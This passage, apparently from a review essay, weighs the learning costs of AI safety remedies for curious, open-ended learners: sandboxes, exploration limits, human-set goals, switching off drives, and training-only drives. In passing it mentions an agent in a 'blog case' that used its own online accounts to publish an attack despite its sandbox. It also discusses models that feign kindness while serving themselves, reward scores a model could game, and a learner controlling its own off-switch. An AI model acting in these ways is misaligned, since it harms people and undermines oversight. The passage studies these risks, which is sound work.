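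Sheth and colleagues say safety work must come before large-scale deployment. They call for mandatory audits of sufficiently capable systems and for tests that change along with the system. They also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety always makes the third worse. One of their examples is OpenClaw, the software behind the agent in the blog case. They cite reports that its registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days of launch, and that an audit found 512 security vulnerabilities there. This example shows that growth can outpace safety checks, but it doesn't show that this is unavoidable. Checks can even help a system learn. In one case, a filter on the Python puzzles a system wrote for itself kept its training from collapsing.

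Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, worries that a model with drives such as curiosity or empowerment might learn to appear kind because people reward it for that, while still putting itself first. Hewson proposes adding a drive to maximize another person's reward. In a conversation, the model would write a reply, imagine the person's next message, and then swap the names so that it could score that message as if it were its own. Training would favour replies that led to high scores.

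Hewson hasn't tested the idea and acknowledges that it assumes people want what the model wants. The idea also ignores harm to third parties. Part of the score comes from a system trained to judge AI replies, so the model could earn a high score when the imagined person sounds like a good assistant, whether or not that person is better off. As with any reward, training on kindness doesn't guarantee that the model will have kindness as a goal.

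### What each remedy costs in learning

A sandbox keeps a system away from the real world, but the system can learn only from what the sandbox contains. A robot trained in a simulation may fail when real blocks slip in ways the simulation didn't include. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training in a rough simulation and testing in a more accurate one. This is cheaper than using real robots, but even the more accurate simulation can differ from the real world. A sandbox must also block harmful actions. The agent in the blog case ran on an isolated virtual machine, which protected its operator's data, but it could still publish the attack through its own online accounts.

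Limits on exploration prevent the learner from discovering whatever lies beyond them. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping a system close to behaviour already known to be safe. This could rule out useful discoveries, since novelty search often succeeded through steps that looked unpromising. Letting a mentor choose the experiments avoids some dangers but makes exploration depend on the mentor's judgement. In Metoyer's first study, a large enough penalty for each reset got agents to learn the task again, but more slowly than when there was no reset. This kind of limit works only if the designer knows which action to penalise.

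When people choose the goals, a system can learn only as fast as they can supply and judge them. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that this can be too expensive at scale, and suggest training models to predict human preferences. But they also cite experiments in which human input made novelty search more efficient. The tool-using robots that followed a hand-written practice order did about as well on several objects as those that chose what to practice based on their progress. Turning a user's wishes into drives saves people some of the work of supplying and judging goals, but the robot may learn little that the user didn't ask for.

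A learner loses little when a drive switches off if it has already found what it needs. Metoyer found that needs that grew back didn't help agents learn the first task any faster than needs that stayed satisfied. Forbes and colleagues describe a method that gradually reduces an added reward to zero during training. This preserves the best behaviour, but the learner goes without the reward's help for part of that time. An open-ended learner has no obvious point at which to switch off its drive, because it may always meet something new. The learner also must not be able to control the switch, or the switch becomes another version of Metoyer's reset.

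If developers use drives only in training, the drives still help the system explore, and developers can test the finished system before people use it. The system stops learning between releases, though developers can partly make up for this by collecting new experience, then training and testing another version. But the trained agent may still be curious after the curiosity bonus is removed, and freezing its weights doesn't stop it from learning if its memory can still change, as it could in Shao and colleagues' coding agent. Developers would have to freeze or clear the memory too, and the agent would then lose useful lessons along with harmful ones, such as the island agents' false notes about climbing.
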